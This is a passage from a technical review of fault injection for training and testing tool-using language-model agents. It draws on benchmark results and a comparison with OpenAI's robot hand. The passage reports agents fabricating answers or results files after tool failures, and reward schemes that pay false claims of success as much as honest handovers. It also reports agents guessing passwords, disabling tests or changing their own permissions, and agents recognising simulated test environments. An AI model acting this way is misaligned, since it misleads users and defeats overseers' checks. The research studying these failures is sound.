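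However, a new agent rarely makes exactly the same calls as those in the log. If a search by customer name failed, the log doesn't show whether a search by email would have worked. A shop that runs its own tools could restore the software and a copy of the database from that day, then try any request on them. It usually can't do this for an outside payment service, so a developer has to guess which other requests would have failed, and a wrong guess could teach the agent a workaround that fails in practice.

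Logs also contain few examples of rare faults. If a fault affects one request in 10,000, a log of 100,000 requests will contain about ten cases. These are enough to replay, but too few to establish how the risk varies with the hour, the type of account and the size of the order. Silent faults are even harder to study, because they enter the incident log only after somebody notices the wrong answer.

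## Keeping each task solvable and correctly scored after a fault is injected

When OpenAI's team changed the block's friction, the robot hand's goal stayed the same, and the simulator could still measure whether the block had reached the requested orientation. Extreme settings can make a physical task impossible, such as motors too weak to turn the block, but automatic domain randomization narrows a setting's range again when the policy does badly at the edge of that range. A language-model agent, however, works out what to do from what its tools return, so a fault that changes a tool's response can change the right answer or make it impossible to reach or know, while the scorer still checks for the original answer.

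Suppose a customer wants to return headphones bought ten days ago, and the shop allows refunds for 30 days. Without a fault, the correct outcome is one refund. The table shows what happens under three faults if the developer leaves the scorer unchanged.

| Fault | Right outcome | Effect of a scorer that checks for one refund |
|---|---|---|
| The order search times out once | One refund, after a retry | Scores the agent correctly |
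| The refund tool is no longer available | No refund; the agent tells the customer and passes the case to staff | Fails every agent, including one that does this |
| The order search gives a purchase date 45 days ago | One refund if another record shows the true date; otherwise the agent can't know | Fails an agent that applies the policy to the date it was given |

The wrong date does the most harm in training. If no other record shows the true date, an agent that applies the policy gets no reward, while one that ignores the date gets full reward. Reinforcement learning would then teach the agent to disregard purchase dates, and the shop would refund orders that really are 45 days old.

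Even a timeout needs care if it affects the refund tool, because a retry may be safe or may pay the customer twice, depending on when the failure happens. *UndoBench* (2026) classifies failures by this timing: before a change, during it, after it but before the confirmation arrives, after the confirmation but before the agent's software saves its progress, or while the agent is undoing a change. The agent gets the same timeout message whether or not a retry is safe, so the developer has to provide a way to check whether the refund went through.

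In AgentNoiseBench, Wang and colleagues require the noise generator to keep each task solvable, so that they can attribute failures to the agent and not to a broken task. They write this condition as a function that equals 1 when the task is still solvable, but their account of the method doesn't explain how to calculate it. In one of their examples, a passenger asks how many suitcases a reservation allows. The true record allows one in economy, and the altered record allows three in first class. The task is still solvable only if another tool call would return the true allowance.

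### How Bench2Robust controls which recovery works

The simplest injectors leave recovery to chance. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026), for example, rejects each tool call with a fixed probability of 10% or 30%. Suppose the order search fails, and one agent repeats the call while another switches to a search by email address. If the injector makes a new draw for every call, a thoughtless retry may succeed where a sensible switch fails. Running more episodes averages out the luck, but both actions then succeed equally often, so the score still can't be used to tell which agent chose better.

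Bench2Robust, the benchmark by Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, fixes the right kind of recovery in advance. At the start of each training episode, the software chooses one of three scenarios:

- **Retrying works.** Tools may fail at random, but none that the task needs stays out of action.
- **A switch is needed.** Two tools can supply the same information, and the software blocks one of them until the episode ends.
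- **Nothing works.** The software blocks every route to completing the task, so the agent should stop and pass the case to a person.

It then handles each tool call as follows:

1. If the scenario blocks the tool, return an error without running it.
2. If the episode has already had five random faults, or this tool has just had two in a row, run the tool normally.
3. Otherwise, draw an outcome from the table below.
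4. For an explicit fault, return the error message without running the tool.
5. For a silent fault, run the tool and alter its response.

| Outcome | Probability | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 60% | The true response |
| Timeout | 6% | A message that the request timed out |
| Rate limit | 5% | A "too many requests" error |
| Server error | 5% | An internal server error |
| Malformed response | 4% | Garbled data |
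| Rejected credentials | 3% | An access error |
| Changed data format | 3% | An error about an unknown or missing field |
| Partial data (silent) | 5% | A response with important fields left empty |
| Stale data (silent) | 4% | An out-of-date status |
| Factual error (silent) | 5% | A value that is wrong by 10% to 25% |

Chen, Nguyen and colleagues describe the 40% fault rate as a severe stress test, not an estimate of how often real tools fail. Because of the limits in step 2, a tool that isn't blocked can't fail three times in a row, so a third consecutive failure always means that the agent should switch or stop. An agent could learn to do so after counting three failures, which would work perfectly in this environment but not during a real outage that clears on the fourth attempt.

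The switching scenario needs tools that can replace each other, so the team added five to the 16 in the retail environment. One searches for products by name, as an alternative to looking them up by identification number. Choosing replacements takes care because a tool can reach the same goal while skipping a safeguard. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) gives the example of an agent that must scan a file and verify its authorization before uploading it. If the scanner is down, the agent can use another scanner or upload the file directly, and a scorer that checks only for the uploaded file would pass both. In the retail environment, a general payment tool that sends money without recording a refund would not be a fair replacement for the refund tool.

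### Results of Bench2Robust

The robustness gap is the success rate on clean tasks minus the rate on the same tasks with faults. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues measured it for seven models on ten sets of tasks. Success fell in 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task set. The largest fall was 46.7 percentage points, from 71.9% to 25.2%, for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on one set of retail tasks. The exception was a rise of 6 points on a set of only 50 airline tasks, which the team attributes to chance. Several of the smallest falls could also be due to chance.

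The team then tried two ways to make the 4-billion-parameter model more robust. The first was reinforcement learning on 937 retail tasks, starting with episodes where retrying works and gradually adding the harder scenarios. The second was adding recovery notes to the model's prompt. The notes list the alternative tools, give rules such as "retry at least once", and include estimates of how often the agent recovers from each error in each tool. The table gives success rates on 402 retail tasks not used in training.

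| Method | No faults | Faults, original tools | Faults, five extra tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.3% | 20.1% | 31.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 64.5% | 26.4% | 38.8% |
| Recovery notes | 65.3% | 36.9% | 43.6% |
| Both | 63.9% | 40.8% | 45.5% |

With the original tools, using both methods cut the robustness gap from about 44 points to 23. The benefit was smaller under milder conditions. When only 5% of calls were faulty, using both raised success from 53.2% to 62.2%.

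The notes helped more than training did, and most of their benefit came from advice a developer could write by hand. In a comparison on all 1,339 retail tasks, the rules and the list of alternatives raised success from 23.2% to 33.7%, while the estimates alone raised it only to 24.9%. The notes stayed fixed in that comparison, but in the main results the software updated the estimates after every test episode based on whether the agent had succeeded. A benchmark shows this immediately, but a shop may not learn for weeks that a refund was wrong.

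Reinforcement learning on retail tasks helped little on other tasks. Without notes, it raised success under faults by 2.7 points on airline tasks and 1.5 points (three tasks out of 200) on a general tool-calling benchmark. The 0.9-point gain on telecom tasks was within the noise. Each trained model comes from a single training run, so the results don't show how much the gains would vary across repeated runs.

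The training gave no reward for stopping correctly when nothing worked. An agent could earn up to 1 for completing a task, and otherwise up to 0.3 depending on how many of the required actions it had taken. In an impossible episode, an agent that admitted the refund had failed would earn no more than one that made the same calls and claimed it had gone through. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues left out a reward for stopping because it might have taught the agent to give up too soon. The agent's handover rate rose from 23.7% to 33.3% once impossible episodes were added to training, but the team doesn't treat this as evidence that the handovers were correct. The test results above cover only solvable tasks.

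### Whether the agent could have detected a false value

The three scenarios control whether a tool is available, but not whether the agent could discover that a response is wrong. The original 4-billion-parameter model completed 33.8% of tasks with a factual error and only 6.2% of those with a server error. Many of the altered values may not have affected the task, in which case the agent could pass without noticing the error. The higher score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model handled factual errors better.

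*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter test for silent faults. It accepts a fault only if the agent can obtain counterevidence before first using the false value. Counterevidence is information that contradicts that value, and it must meet five conditions. The last column of the table applies them to the headphones, which the order search wrongly reports as bought 45 days ago.

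| Condition | Requirement | Evidence that would not count |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The source is at least as authoritative on this fact as the faulty response | The customer's memory of the date |
| Entity | It concerns the same item | A receipt for another of the customer's orders |
| Scope | It concerns the same state or request | The date of a later change to the order |
| Independence | The fault has not altered it to match | A summary page that copies the wrong date |
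| Sufficiency | Together with what the agent already knows, it rules out the false value | A delivery date eight days ago, since the parcel could have been delayed |

A payment record from ten days ago would meet all five. Facts that only the tester knows don't count, and neither do the agent's own statements.

For each fault, He and colleagues also require a recorded example in which the counterevidence appears before the agent first acts on the affected fact or passes it on. A call that only checks the fact doesn't count as acting on it. The example must start from the point where the fault occurs and use only the agent's normal tools, permissions and information. If the payment record became available only after the agent had refused the refund, the agent couldn't have avoided the mistake, and it would be unfair to count it as a failure.

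SSCBench adds four kinds of silent fault to the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench. The first is a false return date that puts a passenger's flight home before the flight out, a contradiction visible in the same response. The second is a false payment type, which arrives with the identifier of the real payment method. The third is a wrong product option, such as the wrong colour, and the agent must compare the order with the product catalogue to catch it. The fourth is a tool that reports a successful change to a flight reservation but leaves it unchanged, which the agent can discover by checking the reservation again.

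Even when the evidence is available, whether the agent sees it in time depends on what the agent does. After the false report of success, one agent may check the reservation before telling the customer that the flight has changed, another may check only afterwards, and another may never check. All three face the same fault, but only the first can consider the evidence before replying.

He and colleagues tested five agents on 120 cases, giving an agent the faulty version of a task only after it had solved the clean one, which produced 1,191 faulted runs. One of the faults was a false report of success. The main analysis of that fault covers 141 runs, counting only each agent's first attempt at each case. The agent relied on the false report in 101 of them. Counterevidence appeared in 44 of those 101 runs, and the agent never saw any in the other 57. It appeared before the agent first used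 the false report in 17 runs and afterwards in 27.

The false report misled the agent in 72% of the 141 runs, but the agent had already seen evidence against it in only 17 of those runs. The published percentages imply that agents saw such evidence first in 57 runs, so they relied on the false report in 30% of those and in all 84 of the others. This comparison doesn't prove that the evidence made the difference, because agents that check more often may also differ in other ways.

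Agents varied widely in their checking. The agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna saw the evidence in time in all 29 of its runs, while the one using DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in none of its 30. Small changes to the interface also affected the results. Removing a cue to look at the reservation again reduced the number of runs with timely evidence from 54 out of 115 to none, and increased the number in which the agent relied on the false report from 76 to all 115.

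Agents often relied on false information even when they had the evidence to detect it. In all 149 main runs with a false return date, they relied on that date even though the response also contained the date of the outbound flight.

The timing of an error also affects how to score it. In 26 of the 27 runs where evidence arrived late, the agent no longer endorsed the false report by the end. A scorer that read only the last message would count these as recoveries, but the customer might already have acted on what the agent said earlier.

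### A procedure for vetting an injected fault

Developers can combine these checks into a short procedure:

1. Run the clean task several times. If the agent usually fails without a fault, its failures with one reveal little about recovery.
2. Write down the right outcome with the fault in place, which may be a handover to staff.
3. Write a script that reaches this outcome in the faulty environment, using only what the agent can see and do. For a silent fault, the script must find counterevidence before using the false value.
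4. If the script switches tools, check that the replacement keeps the original safeguards.
5. Check that the fault occurs when intended, changes nothing else and behaves the same way when repeated. Record how often agents encounter it.
6. Run the scorer on a correct recovery, a wrong action, an honest handover and a false claim of success, and fix it if any of them gets the wrong score.
7. If no script can reach the right outcome, change the environment or leave the fault out of training.

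The repeated clean runs in step 1 matter because agents vary even when nothing goes wrong. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) found that two fault-free runs of the same task by the same model ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. After a timeout, 59.6% of runs matched a clean run, which is within ordinary variation, but only 39.9% did after the loss of a tool. Comparing each faulty run with a single clean run, without that baseline, would have made the timeout look much more harmful than it was.

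Kraishan also automatically checked the injector on every task before collecting data, but the missing-tool fault took effect in only 71% of its runs. In the rest, the agent never called the missing tool when the fault was due. Kraishan excluded those runs. Counting their successes as recoveries would have made the agents look more robust than they were.

Step 6 is needed because a check of the final database can miss a silent fault. In Kraishan's experiment, 60.4% of runs with a corrupted value matched a clean run, almost the same share as in runs without faults. If an agent only reads a wrong value, the error may change what it tells the user but not the database. *AgentFaultBench* (Sachin Gupta, 2026) therefore checks the agent's final response and whether it made the required reads and verification, as well as the files and records it leaves behind.

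A language model can judge whether and where an agent relied on a false value, but it needs testing too. He and colleagues compared several automatic methods with human judgments. The best method correctly identified the exact step where the agent first relied on the false value only 51% of the time. Another method, which had a description of the fault, judged 20 runs in which the agent had not relied on the false value and wrongly flagged 16 of them.

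### Whether to keep faults that make a task impossible

One objection to this vetting is that real tools sometimes fail in ways that make tasks impossible. If a shop's refund service is down all afternoon, the shop needs to know whether its agent will stop, keep trying or look for a way around the problem, and it can't find that out from a test containing only solvable tasks.

Developers can keep such faults if they score the agent on stopping. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this with 102 software repair tasks and 12 kinds of obstacle. Some obstacles require outside help, some allow a repair that the agent can't test, and some clear after a retry. One condition is a control in which the reported bug is already absent. For each, the team wrote a card that lists the right ending and the evidence an agent needs before concluding that it is stuck. For example, an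 agent whose file edit is refused must also check who owns the file or try to change the permissions.

The team tested eight models and found that agents usually discovered they were stuck but kept going. When a task required outside help, agents had enough evidence to stop in 98.6% of runs, after about 7.5 steps on average. They then made another 39 calls on average, and 34.0% of runs used the whole budget of 80 steps. Adding a tool for asking a human, with instructions to use it, cut the share of runs that used the whole budget to 6.7%. The share in which an agent tried something unsafe after it had enough evidence to stop, such as guessing a password or disabling a test, also fell from 3.89% to 0.68%. The team would have missed both the problem and the improvement if it had filtered out the impossible tasks.

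The results also support the worry that led Chen, Nguyen and colleagues to leave out a reward for stopping. With the new tool available, agents gave up in ten runs where the fault would have cleared after two failed calls. Nine of those runs came from GPT-5.6 Terra, whose success rate on recoverable faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%. Mixing impossible tasks with recoverable ones at least exposes unnecessary stopping, because an agent that always stops will fail the recoverable tasks.

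Another option is to make asking for help part of completing the task. In a separate test, Chen, Zhao and colleagues cleared the obstacle once the agent asked for help, then let the agent continue. They also added a monitor that reminded the agent of the evidence it had collected, which raised the success rate from 7.6% to 21.8%. They didn't use this setup for training, but a developer could. The simulated shop would restore the refund tool after the agent passed the case to staff, and the agent would earn its reward by completing the refund. A small penalty for each request would discourage unnecessary ones.

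Keeping impossible tasks without changing the scorer achieves little. Group Relative Policy Optimization trains an agent by comparing several attempts at the same task, so the agent learns nothing if every attempt scores zero.

A better scorer doesn't help when a silent fault leaves no counterevidence, because the agent can't tell the wrong purchase date from a true one. It makes sense to leave such faults out of training, but any estimate of how often the agent will fail should include them. Suppose 20 of every 100 faults in the shop are undetectable and cause a wrong decision, and the agent handles 60 of the other 80 correctly. A test with only detectable faults would give a success rate of 75%, but the true rate would be 60%. The shop could narrow that difference by giving the agent access to payment records, which would make some of the undetectable faults detectable.

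## Working out which fault has occurred: memory in robots, text and prior knowledge in language models

Even when a task with a fault is solvable, the agent has to work out what went wrong. It should retry after a brief timeout, log in again after a login expires, and check a second source when a refund policy is out of date. A robot has a similar problem, because a heavy block and a slippery one need different grips and it has no sensor that detects which one it is holding. OpenAI's robot hand worked this out by handling the block for a few seconds and remembering the results. A language model can also use earlier results, because it reads the whole conversation before each step. It also has considerable knowledge of software before any fault training starts.

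### Memory in the robot hand

The 2018 simulator kept the block's size and weight fixed throughout an episode, so clues from the first few movements stayed useful until the end. To let the policy use them, Andrychowicz and colleagues built it as an LSTM, a neural network that passes a set of numbers, its hidden state, from each time step to the next. They compared it on the real hand with two policies that had no memory and could respond only to the current observation. These two differed in whether a second network, which predicts future reward during training, had memory. All three policies had trained with every randomization. The policy with memory achieved a median of 13 consecutive rotations, compared with 3.5 and 3 for the two without it.

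This comparison is rough because the team ran only ten trials of each policy, at different times, and repairs in between could have changed the hand. But other results support the explanation. In a simulator without randomization, policies with and without memory learned equally fast and performed equally well, so memory helped only when there was something to identify. After five seconds of handling, the team could also correctly tell in 80% of cases, from the network's hidden state, whether the block was larger or smaller than average, even though they had not trained the network to record size.

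Akkaya and colleagues studied this more closely with the 2019 hand, which manipulated a Rubik's cube. They ran 10,000 simulated trials in which the policy had to flip the cube up to 50 times. The first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at about four seconds. The network's weights were fixed during the trials, so any learning had to take place in the hidden state. However, part of the speed-up came from the hand getting a good hold on the cube, which started in a random position and was harder to flip at first.

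The team therefore interrupted some trials after the 10th and 30th flips. When they erased the hidden state, the next flip took longer, even though the cube was still well placed in the hand, and the policy then recovered. When they kept the hidden state but randomly changed the physical settings, the policy slowed down and also failed more often, probably because it was still acting on what it had learned about the old settings. When they disabled a random joint, the failure rate rose sharply and then fell as the trial went on, but the policy never did quite as well as in trials where the joint had been disabled from the start.

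Broader training seems to help a policy identify its environment. Across four policies trained on increasingly wide ranges, accuracy in predicting the block's size from the hidden state rose from 68% to 83%. As with the hand's scores, longer training may explain part of the improvement.

Akkaya and colleagues also disturbed the real hand in ways that training had not included. They put a rubber glove on it, tied fingers together, covered it with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a plush giraffe. The hand still managed several flips and face rotations under each condition. The team did not count successes, so the trials don't show how much its performance dropped.

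### What a language model knows before fault training

Identifying a fault can be written as a problem in probability. If f is a fault and h is everything the agent has seen so far, then

P(f | h) is proportional to P(f) × P(h | f)

P(f) is how common the fault is, and P(h | f) is how likely that fault is to produce what the agent has seen. Suppose timeouts are ten times as common in the shop as expired logins. A message that no authenticated session exists might be 1,000 times as likely after an expired login as after a timeout. That message changes the odds from 10 to 1 in favour of a timeout to 100 to 1 in favour of an expired login.

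The robot hand had to learn both quantities from random draws. A language model's training data includes manuals, source code and forum posts that mention rate limits and expired credentials alongside their causes and remedies. One error message may therefore give the model more information than five seconds of handling gave the hand. Fault training might then need to sample far fewer faults, because it would be teaching the agent to use its prior knowledge.

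The best evidence on recent frontier models comes from *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (Xu and Wu, 2026). Xu and Wu replayed tasks up to a chosen tool call, made that call fail, and continued from the same point with different error messages. Five OpenAI models, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, made three attempts at each of 168 scenarios with each of six messages. The agents could call the task's tools but had no terminal, browser or clock. The table gives the average share of attempts in which the agent recovered.

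| Error message | Expired login | Missing permission | Rate limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that the operation failed | 61% | 0% | 59% |
| The cause | 82% | 0% | 5% |
| The cause and a next step that names none of the agent's tools | 45% | 28% | 6% |
| The cause and the tool to call | 84% | 53% | 88% |

The results for expired logins support the idea of a head start. When told only the cause, the agents usually logged in again with the credentials they had used earlier in the conversation, and also naming the login tool made almost no difference.

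With rate limits, however, knowing the cause made recovery much less likely. Most agents stopped. They seem to have understood the fault correctly, and stopping is reasonable when a service is refusing requests, but in this test an immediate retry would have worked. A real limit might last a second or a day, and an agent can't work out which from general knowledge of rate limits.

Bad advice in an error message could also override what the model knew. For expired logins, the unhelpful advice was to run a terminal command. When this was added to a message that stated the cause, GPT-5.5's recovery rate fell from 76% to 58%, and the more capable GPT-6 Astra's fell from 75% to 6%. In most of its failed attempts, Astra left the repair to the user although the login tool was available. Such advice is common. Xu and Wu examined 3,001 error messages from 150 popular tool servers and found that nearly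 all gave the cause. Of the 949 that also gave a next step, half suggested one that depended on something the server couldn't detect, such as whether the caller had a terminal.

Other evidence is mixed. In AgentFaultBench, Gupta injected faults such as lost requests and lost confirmations into an installation of GitLab, a platform for managing software projects. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol completed every recoverable case with a known outcome (84 and 83 runs), while the much older GPT-4o mini completed 67. But the tasks were small, and the software around all three models had an automatic recovery policy, so the results are weak evidence of what the models could do alone.

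Iannillo and colleagues compared two sizes of the open model gpt-oss, using their fault profile based on bug reports. Average task scores fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and the 120-billion-parameter model kept no larger a share of its fault-free score than the 20-billion-parameter one. If knowledge from text were enough, the larger model should have done better. However, most faults in that profile are permanent, which limits what knowledge could achieve, and size is an imperfect measure of knowledge.

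These studies suggest that current models often understand the cause of a fault when it is named, which is an advantage over a robot that starts with no prior knowledge. They don't show where the understanding came from, since the models' later training may have included failing tools. None of them varied the breadth of fault training either, so it is still a conjecture that prior knowledge can replace broad sampling.

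### The same error in a different place

An error message reaches the model as part of a longer text that the surrounding software assembles. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) tested whether the way this text is assembled affects the model's response. Their two controlled studies covered 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. In the first, each model faced 60 invented scenarios involving three kinds of error. The right response was to repeat the call after a temporary error, correct the call after a fixable error, and stop and tell the user after an unrecoverable error.

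The researchers either left the error in the tool's response, as most software does, or removed the failed call from the conversation and added a note to the end of the user's request. The note gave the name of the tool that failed, the arguments and the same error text. In half of the conversations, they also added a sentence of guidance, for example that a retry should succeed. The table shows how often three of the models took the right action.

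| Model and right action | Error in the tool's response | Error in a note | Note with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, repeat the call | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B, stop | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B, repeat the call | 32% | 92% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B, stop | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, repeat the call | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, stop | 2% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen3-8B never repeated a call after a temporary error in the tool's response, but always did when the same error appeared in a note. Adding guidance to the tool's response raised the retry rate only to 8%. The difference between the note and the tool's response doesn't show that the note helped the model identify the fault, because without guidance the note also made Qwen3-8B carry on after 40% of the unrecoverable errors. The note probably made another call more likely whatever the error was.

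The second study also tested a format that kept the failed call in the conversation and put the note, with guidance, in a new user message after it. Llama-3.3-70B stopped after 95% of unrecoverable errors when the error stayed in the tool's response. It stopped after 2% when the researchers removed the failed call and added the note to the user's earlier request, and after 100% with the new format. Stronger wording did not have the same effect as a new message. Llama-3.1-8B stopped correctly in none of 60 attempts when it was told not to call any tool again, but in 59 when a new user message followed the failed call.

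Woo and colleagues then built the new form into the software that runs the model. On ToolMaze, a benchmark with injected tool failures, it raised success on explicit errors by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. It made no measurable difference on Kraishan's tasks. In a small test where a data service refused a coding agent access, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs with the new form. Without it, the agent using Qwen3-8B reported the problem in 67% of runs and wrote a results file, which had to be made up, in 33%. With Qwen3-32B, both figures were 50%.

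Woo and colleagues did not test frontier models, which may be less sensitive to placement but are still sensitive to wording, as the terminal command showed. Gupta also compared recovery advice with a neutral reminder in 215 pairs of runs with GPT-6.1 Sol. The advice turned success into failure in 17 pairs and helped in none.

In training, the effect of a timeout therefore depends on its wording, where it appears, what advice comes with it and whether the failed call stays in the conversation, whereas the weight of a block is a single setting. Five wordings and three placements already give 15 versions, and an injector that always uses the same one leaves out the other 14. Robotics engineers handle the same problem in images by randomizing lights and textures.

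Developers have an advantage here because they control part of the variation. The shop chooses the software that assembles the conversation, so it can train the agent with the software it uses in production instead of randomizing the placement. It should still vary the wording, which the tools' providers can change at any time. If the shop later switches software, it will need to test the agent again even if the tools and their faults stay the same.

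### Faults that leave nothing to read

Prior knowledge of error messages is of little use when a fault produces no message. Kraishan found that agents treated a tool's response as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an explicit error and 58.8% of runs with a plausible wrong value. Some of the wrong values were caught by luck, since agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs where the call had worked. Asking two Claude models to check every result did not measurably change how often they noticed a problem.

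Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, examined what agents tell the user after a fault. They gave four agents 30 tasks involving real files, databases and a local web server, and injected nine types of fault. They graded the final answers from 2,100 runs as correct, an honest report of failure, or a fabrication, meaning any wrong or unsupported answer presented as fact. Depending on the agent, 19% to 68% of runs ended in a correct answer and 6% to 26% in a fabrication.

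Fabrication rates differed greatly by type of fault. Agents fabricated in 38.3% of runs where a tool returned only part of the data and no error. When the operating system denied permission to read a file, they fabricated in 15.3% of runs and honestly reported failure in 78.1%. These faults affected different tools and tasks, so the team also ran a comparison in which only the content of the response changed.

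| What the tool returned | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| A message that the data was unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

"Fabricated" is a harsh word for some of these answers. In one case, an agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported their total, $32,000, when the true total was $48,750. It added the rows correctly but wrongly assumed that the table was complete.

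As with the out-of-date refund page, the response may show no sign of the fault. If the order search returns three of a customer's six orders, the list looks like a correct one for a customer with three. To detect the fault, the agent has to make a different call, such as one that returns the number of orders on the account. Even then, as He and colleagues point out, the evidence may arrive too late or not at all.

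When the robot hand turns a block, the block's size and weight always affect the movement, so the hand gathers evidence just by doing its job. But an agent can finish a task without ever making the call that would expose a silent fault. Kaynar and colleagues found that in the runs with partial or malformed data, agents repeated the affected call at most once in 91% of cases.

Telling agents to be honest had little effect on this problem. A prompt instructing them not to invent values lowered fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, but fabrication with partial data rose from 38% to 40%. An agent that hasn't noticed the missing rows has no reason to think the instruction applies. Written reasoning seems to help more, since removing it raised fabrication with partial data from 38% to 52%. In Kraishan's results, however, models trained to reason at length noticed faults 9.3 percentage points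 less often than their ordinary counterparts. The two comparisons differ because an ordinary model can also write out some reasoning before it acts.

Prior knowledge was much more useful when the fault was explicit. Kaynar and colleagues blocked agents from changing file permissions in most runs. When they lifted the block, DeepSeek-V4's success rate on the permission fault rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose only from 0% to 4.2%. DeepSeek-V4's prior knowledge was evidently enough to repair the problem once the error appeared, although a company might not want an agent to change its own access.

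### Whether agents can recognize an artificial fault

An agent might also learn to recognize the injector's pattern instead of the fault. Kaynar and colleagues inject faults starting at the first call that matches a chosen target. Kraishan injects a fault once, usually early, and later calls work normally. Both studies tested agents without training them, so a regular pattern did little harm. But an agent trained on such a pattern could learn to distrust a tool's first response and accept its second. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) describes an injector that varies its schedule by task and step, so different tasks don't share a pattern.

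Wording can also reveal that a fault was injected. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compared real tools from the workplace application Lark with simulated versions. Simulators based only on the documentation produced generic error messages instead of the real server's codes and formats. Adding records of how the real tools behaved roughly tripled the similarity between the simulated and real text.

Two studies provide direct evidence that agents notice artificial details. In early runs of *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026), agents inferred that they were in a simulation from equipment readings of zero and placeholder names. The researchers corrected these details and made the clock advance slightly with each tool call. The agents then stopped describing their surroundings as a simulation in their reports, though this doesn't prove that they believed the surroundings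 were real. The new clock may itself be a clue. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of how agents choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task, classed some agents as aware of the simulation, mostly because they noticed that time advanced with each tool call.

These studies concern whole environments and don't show that agents trained on injected faults learn the injector's habits. That idea is a conjecture, but it is worth taking seriously because reinforcement learning strengthens the use of any clue that predicts the rewarded action. The robot hand may have learned its simulator's habits in a similar way, since it failed more often when the team broke the simulator's usual pattern by changing the physical settings partway through a trial.

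Developers can test for this by changing only a fault's wording or timing. If an agent recovers from a timeout on its first call but not from the same timeout on its sixth, it has probably learned something about the injector. Developers can also mix recorded production failures with injected ones and ask another model to tell them apart. If that model can easily spot the injected failures, the agent may be able to as well. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) includes a prompt for a similar task, scoring how likely it is that a tool's response came from a real tool or a language model.

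## Training on randomized faults and testing on faults left out

Domain randomization is supposed to prepare a policy for conditions it was not trained on. OpenAI's team could check this on the real hand, which differed from every simulated one. Agent developers usually check it by reserving some fault types for the test. Studies published since 2025 report gains on such tests, but some of the tests are easier than they appear.

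### Holding out runtime errors

The cleanest experiment, by Zhou and colleagues, uses AgentRobustBench, a benchmark they built from 199 tasks in five older collections. Each task has a request, a list of tools and a known correct call, such as looking up the capital of Brazil. The benchmark applies 22 types of perturbation, in four groups, wherever they fit, which produces 3,522 altered tasks. The table gives the typical robustness gap across 21 models, including OpenAI's o4-mini and open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

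| Group | Types | What changes | Typical gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 4 | Typos in the request; rewording of the request or the tool descriptions | Under 5 |
| Extra tools | 6 | A second tool shares the right tool's name, or similar tools join the list | 10 to 20 |
| Tool metadata | 6 | A tool's name suggests that it is cheap or fast, but its description says otherwise | About 40 |
| Runtime errors | 6 | The first call returns an error message | About 30 |

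Larger models were not reliably more robust. Runtime errors cost the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 37.7 points and the 8-billion-parameter version 29.3.

Zhou and colleagues then trained a small model with domain randomization. Their recipe, ToolRL-DR, modifies an existing one, ToolRL. ToolRL trains Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model, with Group Relative Policy Optimization on about 4,000 clean examples. The model reads a request and a list of tools, writes a call, and earns up to 1 point for format and 3 for correctness. ToolRL-DR keeps the code and settings but replaces every example with an altered one, drawn evenly from the 16 types in the first three groups. Training took about nine hours on two workstation graphics cards.

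Runtime errors can't appear in this kind of training, because the training program never runs the tools and an error message only comes back after a call. The whole fourth group is therefore held out. The table gives accuracy for the original model and the two trained versions.

| Test | Before training | Clean training | Randomized training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered tasks | 60.8% | 63.8% | 64.3% |
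| Text | 59.4% | 61.8% | 63.4% |
| Extra tools | 41.3% | 49.5% | 49.6% |
| Tool metadata | 16.2% | 18.8% | 31.2% |
| Runtime errors (held out) | 37.1% | 32.3% | 41.2% |

The gap on runtime errors was 23.7 points before any of this training, 31.5 after clean training and 23.1 after randomized training. Zhou and colleagues call the reduction of about 27% between the two trained versions their most surprising finding, but the gap after randomized training is almost the same as the original one. Clean training made the model slightly better at ordinary tasks and clearly worse at recovering from errors. Randomized training gave 8.9 points higher accuracy than clean training, but 4.8 of those points make up for that loss and only 4.1 are an improvement on the original model. Zhou and colleagues test statistical significance only against the clean-trained version.

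Results for the individual errors show the same thing in more detail.

| Error on the first call | Before training | Clean training | Randomized training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 54.3% | 47.7% | 54.8% |
| Rate limit | 19.1% | 7.0% | 19.1% |
| Rejected credentials | 19.6% | 10.6% | 21.6% |
| Server error | 39.7% | 33.7% | 47.2% |
| Malformed response | 54.3% | 56.8% | 59.3% |
| Changed data format | 35.7% | 38.2% | 45.2% |

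For the first three errors, randomized training returned the model's scores to roughly their original level. For the other three, it raised scores 5 to 10 points above the original model's, although each score has a margin of error of up to 7 points. A second randomized version, trained with about half of its examples left clean, reached 42.6% on runtime errors overall, which makes the result less likely to be an accident of one training run.

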